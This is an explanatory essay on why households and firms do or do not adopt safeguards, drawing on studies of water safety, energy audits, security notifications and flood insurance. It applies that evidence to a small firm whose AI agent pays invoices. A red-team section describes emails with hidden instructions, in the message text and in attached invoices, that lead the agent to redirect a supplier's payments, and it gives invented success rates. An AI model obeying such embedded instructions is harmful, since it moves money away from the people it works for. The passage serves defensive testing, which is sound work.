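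In *The importance of being informed*, Jalan and Somanathan (2008) told a randomly selected group of households in Gurgaon, a city near Delhi, whether their drinking water had tested positive for faecal contamination, and advised them on purifying it. A control group was told nothing. Among households that were not purifying their water, those that learned it was contaminated were 11 percentage points more likely to start within eight weeks.

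The test kit cost less than 50 cents. In an earlier version of the paper, Jalan and Somanathan compared its effect with those of education and wealth. An extra year of schooling for the household's most educated member was associated with a 4.4-percentage-point higher chance of purifying water, and moving up one quarter of the wealth distribution with a 15-point higher chance. Poverty therefore mattered, but giving households the result of a cheap test made up for a good part of its effect.

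The result is less impressive in a reanalysis of all 1,006 households, including those that already purified their water (Lucas, Cabral and Colford, 2011, *Dissemination of Drinking Water Contamination Data to Consumers*). Of the households that learned of contamination, 8.2% started purifying, compared with 3.8% of the control group. But 6.1% stopped, compared with 2.1% of the control group, perhaps because some concluded that their method was not working. By the end, 47% of each group purified their water, although the informed group had started about three percentage points lower.

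About half of all households were not purifying at the start, so by a rough calculation, about 15% of the non-purifiers who learned of contamination began to purify, compared with 7% of non-purifiers in the control group. About 85% of the non-purifiers who learned of contamination still did not purify.

Information about arsenic in wells in Bangladesh had a much larger effect. Arsenic has no taste, colour or smell, so people can drink it for years without noticing. Researchers tested wells, labelled them safe or unsafe, and advised people with unsafe wells to use another one. *Can information alone change behavior?* (Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues, 2007) estimates that knowing its well was unsafe raised a household's chance of switching within a year by 37 percentage points. Households that switched spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before.

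The safer wells were there before the tests, and the walk to them was just as long. Households that started making the walk after the tests had evidently not decided earlier that avoiding the arsenic wasn't worth it. This is strong evidence that people had a need they could not express because they did not know about the danger.

The study was not randomised, but whether a well contained arsenic had nothing to do with who owned it, so chance divided people between safe and unsafe wells much as random assignment would have. In Lucas and colleagues' raw figures, 60% of people with unsafe wells had switched within 6 to 12 months, compared with 14% of those with safe wells and 8% of people in neighbouring areas without the programme. They consider the comparison with neighbouring areas open to serious bias because the populations differed from the start. In the programme areas, 40% of people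 with unsafe wells had still not switched.

Information about the household's own well seems to have been essential, since Madajewicz and colleagues found that behaviour did not change without it. Likewise, a general article about prompt injection may do less to change the wholesaler's behaviour than a test in which the firm's own agent follows a hidden instruction.

*Clear Waters, Bright Futures* tested whether people respond more to news of a danger when they are also told the remedy. A few months later, 40% of households given only test results for their water had started purifying it, compared with 48% of those also given advice on how to do so and 1.5% of those given neither. Neighbours of the informed households hardly changed their behaviour, so the news did not spread by itself.

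The newest of these trials shows most clearly that people can learn about a danger and still not act. *An information intervention in India reduces consumption of arsenic-contaminated drinking water* (Priyam, Salicath and Sutter, 2026) studied 2,334 low-caste households in Bihar, in northern India. In some villages, household heads watched an eight-minute video about arsenic and cheap ways to avoid it, then learned whether their own water was safe. In the control villages, they watched a video about tiger conservation.

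Among households whose heads watched the arsenic video individually, the share that knew anything about arsenic had risen from 1.3% to 86.4% a year later. The share using safe water practices rose much less, from about 2% to 8–9%. No household switched to another well. For the poorest households, a safe well is often far away, and filters and bottled water are expensive. Many households also had little reason to act, because only 34% had water above the World Health Organization's arsenic limit at the start.

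| Place or study | What people learned | Acted | Acted without the information | Informed but did not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgaon, households not yet purifying | Own water contaminated, how to purify it | about 15% | about 7% | about 85% |
| Bangladesh, unsafe wells | Own well unsafe | 60% | 8% | 40% |
| *Clear Waters, Bright Futures* | Own test result | 40% | 1.5% | 60% |
| *Clear Waters, Bright Futures* | Own test result, how to purify water | 48% | 1.5% | 52% |
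| Bihar | Own test result, dangers and remedies | 8–9% | about 5% | over 90% |

These studies measured different actions over different periods, so the rows can't be used to rank the campaigns. In every row, some people acted once they knew, but many others still did not.

### Changing only the price

People who already know about a product can be very sensitive to its price. Burlig, Jina and Sudarshan (2024), in *The value of clean water*, ran an experiment in rural Odisha, in eastern India, with a company that treats groundwater locally and delivers it to homes. In 40 villages, households could buy the water at a randomly chosen discount. The discounts were 10%, 50% and 90%, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty policies.

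Households could order the same water from the same company at different discounts. According to a University of Chicago summary (2026), 89% to 90% of households ordered it when the price was very low, and demand fell quickly as the price rose. A household that buys the water at a 90% discount but would not buy it at a 10% discount has not overlooked the product.

Such a household may still value the water highly. J-PAL's *Delivering Clean Water to Households in India* reports that households were willing to pay about $1.65 a month for it. Households in another group, who could take free water or exchange some of it for money, gave up $5.25 a month to keep enough drinking water. The first group may have offered less because poor households had little cash to spend. Similarly, a firm that refuses to pay for a safeguard has not necessarily decided that it is worthless.

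The experiment does not show what a discount would do for a product that people have never heard of. The company offered every household in the trial a simple product at the door, which removed most other barriers. J-PAL's *Designing information campaigns to increase adoption of healthy behaviors* (2021) recommends providing information where lack of awareness is the main barrier, and possibly adding incentives where cost or effort is a concern. A vendor following that advice needs to know which barrier its customers face.

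### A trial of information and free installation

A vendor could find out with a two-by-two trial. It would randomly assign small firms that use its AI agent without payment approval to four groups. One group would get nothing, another an explanation of prompt injection and instructions for turning on approval, another free installation, and the last both. In the installation-only group, the installer would have to offer approval as part of a routine set-up, without explaining the attack, so that those firms don't get the information too.

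In an invented result, these shares of firms are using approval three months later:

| | No installation | Free installation |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 5% | 7% |
| Information | 9% | 20% |

Information alone adds 4 points and installation alone adds 2. If the effects only added up, firms that got both would reach 5 + 4 + 2, or 11%. They reach 20%, so combining the two adds another 9 points.

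Those 9 points cannot be credited to either cause alone, because they appear only when the vendor provides both information and installation. Information adds 4 points on its own and 13 when firms also get help with installation. Installation adds 2 points on its own and 11 when firms have already been informed. A vendor that tested information alone would see only the 4-point gain and might conclude that awareness hardly matters.

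Some of this surplus is normal when people have to pass several barriers. Information multiplied uptake by 1.8 and installation multiplied it by 1.4, so if these effects multiply, we might expect both together to raise uptake 2.52 times, to 12.6%. The rest of the surplus could arise if newly informed firms need more help than firms that already knew about the attack. Suppose 10% of firms already know about it. Half of these use approval, and 70% would use it if offered free installation. Information reaches another 40% of firms, of which one in ten sets up approval unaided and about one in three accepts free installation. These numbers reproduce all four results in the table.

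Other barriers would leave different patterns, as in these invented examples:

| What mainly holds firms back | Neither | Information | Installation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not know the danger | 5% | 18% | 6% | 20% |
| Setting up approval is too much work | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| Both of these | 5% | 9% | 7% | 20% |
| They know the danger and do not want approval | 5% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

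The radon experiment in Columbus had the same design, but with a video about local risk instead of information, and instructions for testing instead of installation. If the separate effects of the video and the instructions simply added together, 8.5% of undecided homeowners who received both would have ordered a test, but 18.7% did, about 10 points more. Among people who had already decided to test, the expected figure was 34.9% and the actual figure was 35.8%. They seem to have needed only the instructions. The groups of undecided people were small, so the 10-point difference is uncertain.

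The vendor would need about 350 firms in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point effect in the invented example. With 100 in each group, it could easily mistake a real effect for chance.

### Why not just ask?

Asking owners why they lack payment approval would be much cheaper than running a trial, but it could not establish the reason, because the same owners might give different answers depending on what help they had received. In the invented trial, at least nine firms in every hundred adopt approval only when they get both an explanation and an offer of installation, provided that neither puts anyone off. Before the trial, the owners of these firms cannot name an attack they have never heard of, so they might say the firm is too small to need protection. After reading only the explanation, they might truthfully say they have no time to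 set up approval. If they receive only the offer of installation, they might say they see no need for it.

Questions can also create the awareness they are supposed to measure, as when the interviewer in the messaging study mentioned tampering. In Bihar, knowledge of arsenic in the control group rose from 2.0% to 29.5%, although these households had watched only the tiger video and never learned their water test results. Priyam and colleagues suggest that the testing itself had alerted them to arsenic. The vendor should therefore check its own records for which firms use approval, and leave any interviews until the trial is over.

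## How can needs that nobody has voiced be found?

Customers who can't describe a need still leave evidence of it in what they do, what goes wrong for them and the workarounds a few of them build. Safeguard designers can study that evidence to learn what customers in general are missing. An organisation that wants to find its own unmet needs can let an outsider examine it, and outsiders sometimes do this uninvited.

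| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | People doing ordinary work | A researcher watches the choices they make without thinking | Moments where a safeguard would fit | Rare harms almost never occur while somebody is watching |
| Lead-user research | People who met the problem early or in a worse form | A researcher finds them and studies their homemade remedies | A need together with a remedy | The remedy may be too much for ordinary customers |
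| Incident review | Records of past harm | An analyst asks which missing safeguard would have stopped each case | A ranking of safeguards | Records leave out harm that nobody noticed |
| Trial offer | A safeguard | A vendor offers it to some customers and counts the takers | What people do, not what they say | People may refuse because they don't know what it is for |
| Audit | One organisation's records, equipment and staff | An expert compares them with good practice | Recommendations | Some recommendations are not worth following |
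| Penetration test or red-team test | A working system and permission to attack it | Testers try to break in or mislead it | A demonstrated failure | Testers try only the attacks they know |
| Outside scan | Computers visible on the internet | A researcher looks for a known flaw and writes to the owners | A warning to people who never asked | The warning does not reach the right person |

### Learning from customers without asking them

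An observer should look for choices more than for harms. If 2% of firms lose money through an AI agent each year, an observer watching one firm would wait an average of 50 years to see a loss. But every owner has to decide what the agent can access, so an observer who sits in on 20 set-ups has an 88% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that one owner in ten makes. The observer might notice a problem that no owner would report, such as granting access to the bank account as casually as to the calendar because both are boxes on the same screen.

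Watching people work can also show where their actions differ from what they say. The engineers in the experiment by Bappy and colleagues discussed security in an interview and then left it out of their prompts, so a team that had only interviewed them would have wrongly concluded that they included it.

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, recommends looking for "lead users", people at the leading edge of a market who have a need before most customers do. Lead users can also come from other markets where people face a similar problem in a more extreme form. For payments by AI agents, a lead user might be the accounts department of a large construction company that has received fake invoices for years. Before changing a supplier's bank details, the department now calls the supplier on a number it already had. The same rule would suit an AI agent that makes payments, though the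 department may never have used one.

Lead users are rare, so questioning a large sample of customers is a slow way to find them. Researchers often do better by asking someone with a strong interest in the subject to name a person who knows more about it, then asking that person the same question, and so on.

In *Performance assessment of the lead user idea-generation process for new product development*, Lilien, Morrison and colleagues compared this approach with conventional methods inside the manufacturer 3M. They projected that the average lead-user project would bring in $146 million a year after five years, more than eight times the forecast for the average conventional project of the same period. These figures are forecasts, and the comparison involved only 5 ideas from lead users and 42 from other sources, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The lead-user ideas scored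 higher for the newness of the needs they addressed (8.3 compared with 5.3), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The research team included von Hippel and a 3M scientist who had helped turn the search by referral into a practical procedure, so the team had a stake in the method it was measuring.

Incident records show which dangers have already hurt somebody. A vendor might collect 60 cases in which criminals took money through an agent, and find that 50 of the firms had payment approval switched off. To learn whether that setting mattered, the vendor has to compare those firms with its other customers. If 83% of the others also have approval off, the victims were no more likely than anyone else to lack it. If only half do, criminals robbed firms without approval five times as often as firms with it.

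In a trial offer, the vendor measures behaviour directly by adding a menu item called "Require approval for new accounts" and counting who switches it on. Some owners may pass over it only because they have never heard of hidden instructions, so the vendor should show a random half of its customers a sentence about this attack beside the menu item. If 4% switch approval on without the sentence and 12% with it, about 8% of customers would never have requested the feature but want it once they know why it exists. Software companies sometimes save money by advertising a feature before building it and counting the clicks, but doing this with a safeguard would alarm people and then leave them unprotected.

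### What factories do after an energy audit

Unlike these methods, an audit shows a particular firm what it lacks. The energy audits that the US government has paid for since 1976 show how much of the advice firms use. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed about 39,000 recommendations to 9,034 small and medium-sized factories. Teams of engineering students and academics studied each factory's energy bills, interviewed the managers, toured the plant to check things like lighting and air leaks, and wrote a report. They telephoned again, usually six to nine months later, to ask what the factory had done.

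The average recommendation cost $7,400 to carry out and was expected to save $5,600 a year. Factories adopted 53% of the recommendations. There was no control group, so nobody can say how many they would have carried out anyway.

The refusals are more informative, because a manager who turns down a written recommendation that states the cost and savings knows about it. Between 1991 and 2000, the audit teams recorded one or more reasons for each of 12,147 rejected projects.

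| Reason for not adopting | Share of rejected projects |
|---|---|
| Still considering it | 27.1% |
| Too expensive initially | 7.1% |
| No staff to analyse or carry it out | 6.8% |
| Cash flow | 6.7% |
| Not worthwhile | 5.7% |
| Will do it later | 5.3% |
| Return on investment too low | 5.1% |
| Impractical | 4.9% |
| Disagrees with the recommendation | 2.4% |
| Bureaucratic restrictions | 2.0% |

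Firms that gave the most common answer had gone from never having considered a project to being undecided about it. Other answers are hard to interpret. "No staff" could be a real cost that the auditors left out, or a polite way to end the phone call. Anderson and Newell found that up to 93% of the rejections could have an economic reason and up to 82% an institutional one, such as a plant manager needing approval from head office. The two groups overlap so much that the figures do not show which kind of reason mattered more.

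The typical factory seems to have followed a rule of accepting projects that paid for themselves within about 1.2 years and refusing slower ones. For a project that lasts ten years, this means turning down returns of almost 80% a year. Small manufacturers describe similar limits in surveys, so the limits are probably deliberate. Anderson and Newell point out that a lack of information is unlikely to explain these strict limits, since the factories knew about the projects. But even among projects that paid for themselves almost at once, factories adopted only about 70%.

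### Advice to Indian textile companies

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what outside advice can add. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting on management practices to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. Adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year (an earlier version of the study estimated 11%) by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories. Within three years, the firms that received advice had opened more plants.

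Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not already adopted these profitable practices. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because managers' limited time kept better-managed firms from expanding and taking their customers.

The result suggests that firms can overlook something valuable for years, even in an old industry. Information alone may not have been enough, because a consultant can help a firm adopt a practice as well as point it out. The textile firms could also see the benefit in their own output, unlike most firms that start approving their agent's payments.

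### Warning strangers about their own computers

Factories had to express interest before they got an energy audit, and an owner who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to do so. In computer security, researchers can reach some people who are unaware of a problem by scanning the internet for computers with a known flaw and writing to whoever runs them.

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let strangers read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks after it became public in 2014, researchers still found nearly 600,000 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that owners probably could not repair and randomly divided the contacts for the rest into two groups. They emailed each contact in the first group a list of its vulnerable machines, and did the same for the second group nine days later.

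Within a day, 20.6% of the operators in the first group had repaired at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting for the warning. After eight days the shares were 39.5% and 26.8%. Both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks of the second mailing. Since everybody had received the warning by then, the experiment can't show whether the second group would have caught up without it.

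All seventeen operators who answered a short survey had known about Heartbleed and acted on it before the email came. When asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, they mostly said that they did not control those machines or that their own scans must have missed them. They knew about the danger but not everywhere they were exposed to it. A firm that has read about prompt injection could be in the same position if nobody there has noticed a new AI feature in its accounting software.

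*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) studied less famous problems. Some operators had left industrial control systems open to the internet. Others had firewalls that were strict about traffic using the older internet addressing system (IPv4) but lax about the newer one (IPv6), and others ran servers that criminals were using to flood victims with traffic. Only 46% of the 57 people who answered its survey already knew about the problem.

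| Problem | Operators who received a notice | Operators who did not | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 39.5% had begun repairs | 26.8% had begun repairs | 8 days |
| Exposed industrial control systems | Three times the repair rate of the control group | | 2 weeks |
| Lax IPv6 firewalls | 2.4 times the repair rate of the control group | | 2 weeks |
| Servers used to flood victims | No significant difference | | 2 weeks |

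The figures for control systems and firewalls are for detailed messages sent directly to the operators. They look large because the control groups repaired so little. Even the best notice got no more than 18% of operators to act, and most operators who acted repaired only some of their machines. For ethical reasons, Li and colleagues warned everyone with a lax firewall, so that problem had no true control group, and the comparison is with the weeks before the notices. Earlier campaigns had covered the servers used in floods, so their operators may already have heard the warnings.

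A second notice a month later made no difference. Li and colleagues think the remaining operators were the wrong people to contact, had decided against repairs, or could not make them. They think these operators had probably not just missed the first email.

Interviews with German website owners cast doubt on that last point. Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, studied sites that criminals had altered to send visitors to fake pharmacies and casinos. The sites redirected only visitors who clicked on a search result. An owner who typed in the address saw the normal site, so some of these attacks went unnoticed for months, during which the owners had no reason to ask for help.

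The researchers notified 581 owners twice and did not notify a control group of 205. After eight weeks, 42% of the notified sites were clean. Notified owners took about 40 to 42 days on average to repair their sites, compared with 52 days for the control group. The warnings came from a university, the owner's hosting company or the government's computer emergency team, and mentioned technical consequences, damage to the owner's reputation or neither. Neither the sender nor the consequences mentioned made a significant difference.

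Hennig and colleagues then telephoned owners who had not repaired their sites and reached 210 of them. At least 89 did not know of the email or could not remember it. One owner said it was hard for any such message to stand out among the spam that arrives every day. So some people who seemed to have ignored a warning were still unaware of the danger.

Delivery was a worse problem in another experiment, which sent 35,832 reports of flaws in web applications. Only 5.8% reached the owners. Owners who read a report had about a 40% chance of repairing the flaw. Multiplying these rates suggests that just over 2% of the reports led to repairs. A researcher who saw only that figure could mistake failed delivery for indifference among owners.

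Even when a notice arrives, the recipient may think the repair is someone else's job. Researchers who interviewed 24 IT operators at web-hosting companies and agencies found that most knew about such notices and handled them routinely. But the operators often gave repairs a low priority because of the cost, or because they considered the flaw the customer's responsibility. The customer may assume that the hosting company handles security. An AI vendor and a small firm could easily each assume that the other is responsible for an agent's permissions.

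### Attacking the wholesaler's agent

Researchers could detect Heartbleed without exploiting it, but nobody can scan the internet in the same way for firms like the wholesaler. To find out whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, somebody has to send it some, and doing so without permission is an attack. The vendor can see which customers give their agents access to a bank account without requiring approval, but it can't tell from the settings what those agents would do.

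A red-team tester works with the customer's permission. Suppose the vendor offers the wholesaler a red-team test, and the owner agrees, expecting a routine check. The tester begins by listing everything the agent reads, everything it can do, and everything that would stop it from doing the wrong thing. The agent reads all incoming mail, including mail from strangers. It can change suppliers' details and pay invoices, and the tester finds nothing that would stop it from doing the wrong thing.

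The tester then sets up a copy of the agent, connected to a practice bank account, and sends it 30 emails. All of them ask the agent to replace a supplier's account number with the tester's. These are invented results:

| Where the request appears | Emails | Agent changed the account number |
|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 10 | 0 |
| Hidden in the text of an email | 10 | 2 |
| Hidden in an attached invoice | 10 | 5 |

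An owner who had tried only the obvious request would have concluded that the agent was safe. With the hidden requests, the owner sees a payment go from the practice account to a stranger's, and the firm has to decide for the first time who may change a supplier's bank details. The staff all knew to ask the owner, but nobody had told the agent to do so.

The tester recommends removing the agent's permission to edit suppliers' details and requiring the owner to approve payments to new accounts. After these changes, another 30 hidden requests produce no payments. If an attack fails in all n tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so 30 failures can't rule out a rate of 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 failures, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Payment approval is more reassuring than a test in which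 no attack succeeds, because an owner who reads what they approve can stop a payment even when an email fools the agent.

In the earlier example, approving payments to new accounts was worth a net $274 a year. An owner who follows the factories' rule of recovering the money within 1.2 years would pay at most about $330 for a test that leads to this change. If only half of all agents fail the test, the limit falls to about $165, which would not buy much of an expert's time. Vendors could automate the test, or spread its cost over many customers with the same set-up.

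The owner could also skip the test and switch approval on, since that is so easy. A test is more useful when the remedy is expensive or difficult, when nobody knows which remedy is needed, or when the owner would not believe a general warning. A demonstration might persuade such an owner, as test results for their own wells persuaded households in Bangladesh. *Make notifications great again* provides some evidence against this. It reports that when operators of misconfigured name servers, the computers that look up internet addresses, were notified of the flaw, notices that demonstrated it did no better than plain ones. But those notices were emails from strangers, while a customer who agrees to a test is at least expecting the report.

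A test can't find a danger that the tester hasn't imagined. For example, a tester who knows about hidden text may never try a false invoice that looks ordinary. It helps to use testers with different backgrounds and to add attacks from incident records and lead users.

### Assistants that raise a danger unasked

An AI assistant could help in a small way by looking for unvoiced needs whenever somebody sets up an agent. If the owner gives the agent access to a bank account, the assistant might point out that the agent also reads mail from strangers and suggest requiring approval for payments. The owner would get the warning while making the choice, without having to know to ask for it.

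Current models can identify more problems than they report unprompted. In the coding experiment by Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was about 52 percentage points more likely to identify flaws in its own code when asked about bugs than to warn of them unasked. This gap is a rough upper limit on what users could gain if the model checked its work and reported what it found without a prompt. The actual gain could be smaller because users may not act on a warning, especially if they have seen many false alarms.

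False alarms matter most when real dangers are rare. If a share b of the set-ups that an assistant examines are dangerous, the assistant detects a share d of those, and it wrongly warns about a share f of the safe ones, then

share of warnings that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Take an assistant that detects 76% of dangers and wrongly warns about 10% of safe set-ups. The table shows the result for 1,000 set-ups.

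| Dangerous set-ups | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 38 | 95 | 29% |
| 500 (50%) | 380 | 50 | 88% |

The assistant is equally accurate in both rows. In the first row, users would learn that seven in ten warnings are wrong and might stop reading them. A designer can get closer to the second row by having the assistant warn users only in risky situations, such as when an agent that reads outside mail gains the ability to spend money.

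Checking alerts also takes time. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reported 1,300 leak alerts a month at one organisation, which would take about 108 hours to check at five minutes each. A building supplies business with a dozen staff could not keep up with even a fraction of those alerts.

An assistant can warn only about what it examines, so finding more needs can also mean less privacy. It can notice that an agent is allowed to pay new accounts without approval by checking a few settings, without reading any mail. But to notice that two branches of the same builder should not see each other's invoices, it would have to read correspondence that nobody asked it to read, perhaps on the vendor's computers. Employees may also object if the assistant reports their mistakes to a manager, and some would move their work to a tool that doesn't. A vendor could reduce these problems by having the assistant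 check settings before content and show warnings only to the person making the choice. An assistant that reads more mail is also more exposed to hidden instructions, including instructions not to warn the user.

### When the tester also sells the cure

A company that sells both tests and remedies earns more when its tests find a problem. The customer can't easily dispute the finding, because they knew nothing about the danger until the company described it.

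Energy advisers have promised too much. Anderson and Newell cite studies in which programmes sponsored by utilities typically achieved only 50% to 80% of the predicted savings, and one in which home insulation earned about 10% a year where engineers usually estimated 50% or more. The university teams, which had no equipment to sell, may have done better. Where their notes allow a comparison, savings were higher than predicted in 121 cases and lower in 83. But the teams made such notes for very few projects, and some of the figures are firms' own estimates for work they never carried out. Engineers can also overestimate savings in good faith, by measuring them under ideal conditions that real buildings don't match.

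Researchers with nothing to sell also raise false alarms. Of the 48 people who replied personally to the firewall notices from Li and colleagues, 12 disputed the finding. Six said they had set up the firewall that way on purpose, and five said the address now belonged to a different machine. People with a complaint may be more likely to write back, so the true share of false alarms was probably lower than a quarter.

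A customer can guard against invented or exaggerated failures by paying a fixed fee to a tester who has no fix to sell. It can also ask for the emails that fooled the agent and resend them itself, which would easily expose an invented failure. Exaggeration is harder to spot, because a successful attack shows that something can happen but not how often it will. The tester should therefore have to state what knowledge and access an attacker would need and how much they could take.

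Testers can also have an incentive to understate problems, because a vendor that pays for a test of its own agent would like a clean report and the tester may want to be hired again. To guard against both understatement and exaggeration, a large customer or an industry association could give the tester two extra copies of the system, one with a planted flaw and one that somebody else has already checked, without saying which is which. A tester who misses the planted flaw isn't looking hard enough, and one who reports a serious failure in the checked copy should have to reproduce it.

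## Do incidents, warnings and reminders make people act, and for how long?

An owner who has just watched a test payment go to a stranger will probably switch on payment approval that afternoon. An owner who reads about a robbery at another firm may plan to do it next week and then forget. Incidents like these draw attention to a danger for a while, but an attack may not come until years later. Some of the best evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from flood insurance, which American homeowners have to renew every year.

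### Flood insurance after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the US does not cover floods. Homeowners can buy separate flood insurance from a program in which the federal government sets the price and does not raise it after a home floods. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied these policies from 1990 to 2007, when 92% of the counties in the sample had at least one large flood. Given a town's geography, whether it floods in a particular year is largely random. Gallagher could therefore estimate a flood's effect by comparing the number of policies per person with the number in the year before the flood.

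Flood insurance policies per person were up 8% in the year of the flood and 9% the year after, so a town with 100 policies before the flood would have about 109 the year after. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was no longer statistically detectable. The same rise and fall followed when another flood hit the same town. Homeowners had little to learn from one more flood, because most towns had decades of flood records and displayed official maps of the risk.

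Homeowners in towns that stayed dry also bought more flood insurance if they shared a local television market with a flooded town. Their increase was about a third as large as in flooded towns and lasted six years. Once Gallagher accounted for television, living close to the flood made little difference. Viewers responded just as much when the flooded town's flood history was unlike their own, which suggests they were not working out what the flood meant for their own homes.

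Some of the increase in insurance purchases in flooded towns may have been compulsory, because the government requires some people who receive disaster aid to keep flood insurance. This requirement does not explain why people bought more insurance after seeing a flood on television.

The increase may have faded because people forgot the flood, or because those who remembered it moved away. Uptake fell faster in growing towns, which have more newcomers, but counties with high and low migration did not differ clearly. Similarly, a firm's employees can forget an attack, or the employee who dealt with it can leave.

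### Did people learn something, or were they reminded?

Company managers have also reacted strongly to disasters that missed them. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) compared US firms just outside a hurricane's disaster area with firms farther away. The nearby firms increased their cash reserves by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average. Reserves rose for four quarters and returned to their old level over the next year. Firms reacted this way only the first two times a hurricane came close.

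Dessaint and Matray consider this an overreaction, because one hurricane does not make another more likely. A nearby firm had only a 6% chance of a direct hit from a major hurricane, and a hit would reduce its market value by about $14 million. The expected loss was about $840,000, and the firm set aside nearly 18 times as much. A reserve has to cover the whole loss if it happens, so that comparison is a little unfair, but investors also seemed to treat the extra cash as wasteful. Professional investors made a similar mistake. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers near a disaster avoided shares of firms in the disaster area more than distant managers did, and that this bias faded with time.

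Dessaint and Matray argue that the managers already knew about the risk of hurricanes and that the near miss reminded them of it. Managers who had just discovered the danger would still have known about it 21 months later and would have had no reason to return to their old reserves. By this reasoning, a lasting change suggests that people learned something new from an event rather than being reminded of something they already knew.

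*Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) found both patterns after a single storm. The increase in insurance disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone, but was highly persistent just outside it, where the risk was also substantial. Perhaps people outside had taken the map to mean that they were safe. The distinction is imperfect, because people can forget what they learned, or keep renewing a policy without thinking about it. But it suggests that news of prompt injection could have a more lasting effect on owners who had never heard of it than on those who had.

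The fading of an incident's effect also matters less when a safeguard needs only one decision. Suppose that an owner who reads about an attack has a 10% chance of switching on approval in the first week, and that this chance halves each week. About 19% of owners will eventually switch it on, more than half of them in the first week. If the setting stays on, their firms remain protected after the owners have forgotten the story. If it expires every year, like flood insurance, most firms may let it lapse. The vendor also has to act quickly, because an owner who hasn't switched it on after four weeks has only about a 1% chance of ever doing so.

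### What firms do after an attack

In DSIT's UK breaches survey, 61% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year said they had acted to prevent another, and 37% had done nothing. When the incident had a material outcome, such as lost money or files, 83% acted. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0, so some of those that did nothing may have had little to fix. The answers don't show how long the changes lasted.

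Attacks on other organisations seem to have a weaker effect. In follow-up interviews in October and November 2025, organisations of all sizes brought up highly publicised attacks without prompting. Many said the attacks had made security a higher priority, and one described a board worried by "the building cadence of catastrophic stories". Others doubted the news had changed anything. The survey results were also mixed.

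| Measure | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses: trained staff in the past year | 19% | 19% |
| All businesses: require two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% |
| All businesses: restrict administrator and access rights | 68% | 73% |
| All businesses: a board member is responsible for security | 27% | 31% |
| Businesses with 10–49 staff: assessed security risks | 48% | 41% |
| Businesses with 10–49 staff: have a formal security policy | 59% | 52% |
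| Businesses with 10–49 staff: have a continuity plan covering security | 53% | 44% |

Several technical protections became more common after the publicity, although training did not. The survey cannot show that publicity was the reason, and some of these increases only reversed a fall the year before. Businesses of the wholesaler's size did worse. The share that assessed their security risks rose from 41% to 48% in 2024, then fell back to 41%. This looks like the pattern in flood insurance, but tight budgets, which smaller organisations in particular complained about, could also explain it.

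The share of businesses that recognised any government guidance rose from 38% to 58% in a year, although interviewers had added two new schemes to the list they asked about. But among businesses that recognised any guidance, the share that had done nothing in response also rose, from 39% to 46%. Perhaps the guidance had reached businesses that were less interested in it.

News can still help someone inside a firm who already wants a safeguard. Some of the people interviewed had used reports of attacks to persuade senior managers to pay for security. If the money buys permanent protection, it doesn't matter much that the managers soon stop thinking about the attack.

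The survey cannot show whether AI incidents in 2026 changed what firms do, because its fieldwork ended in December 2025. An AI vendor could study this by adapting Gallagher's television comparison. If builders' trade magazines covered an attack on an AI agent and florists' magazines did not, the vendor could check whether more builders than florists turned on payment approval afterwards, and how many still used it a year later.

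### Reminders for people who already want to act

A reminder can bring a safeguard to mind before an attack happens. In *Getting to the Top of Mind*, Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2010) tested savings reminders with banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines. They theorize that people save too little because they overlook some future expenses, such as school fees, and that reminders make people more likely to think of them. The banks sent monthly texts or letters to randomly chosen customers who had just opened savings accounts.

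Reminders increased the average amount saved by about 6%, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also raised the share of customers who reached their savings goal by 3 percentage points, from 55% according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. A bank would therefore have to remind about 33 customers for one more to reach their goal, which is worthwhile if text messages cost almost nothing. The bank in Peru paid almost a dollar for each letter and stopped sending them after the study.

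The content of the reminders mattered. At a bank in Peru, reminders that named what the customer was saving for increased savings by 16%, while general ones had no detectable effect. Timing may have mattered too. The successful reminders arrived shortly before a deposit was due, when customers could still act on them. The bank also gave some customers a photograph of their goal when they opened the account, and gave others a piece of a jigsaw puzzle showing it after each deposit, but neither gift increased savings. A later version of the study, *Getting to the Top of the Mind* (Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, 2016), reported that messages mentioning both the goal and a financial incentive worked especially well. Additional reminders to customers who were late with a deposit had no detectable effect.

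An AI vendor could apply this by telling a firm, on the day it connects its agent to a bank account, that the agent can now pay new accounts without approval. A general security newsletter would probably be less effective.

Everyone in these experiments had already chosen to save. In the Philippines, bank staff offered the account to 10,056 people and only 2,314 opened one, so the experiment tested reminders on less than a quarter of the people approached. It shows how much reminders help people who forget, but it shows little about people who are unaware or uninterested. In the earlier invented example, where half the firms that were ready to use payment approval forgot about it, a perfect reminder would double uptake from 7.2% to 14.4%. It would not help the 70% of firms that did not know about the danger or the remedy, unless it also explained both.

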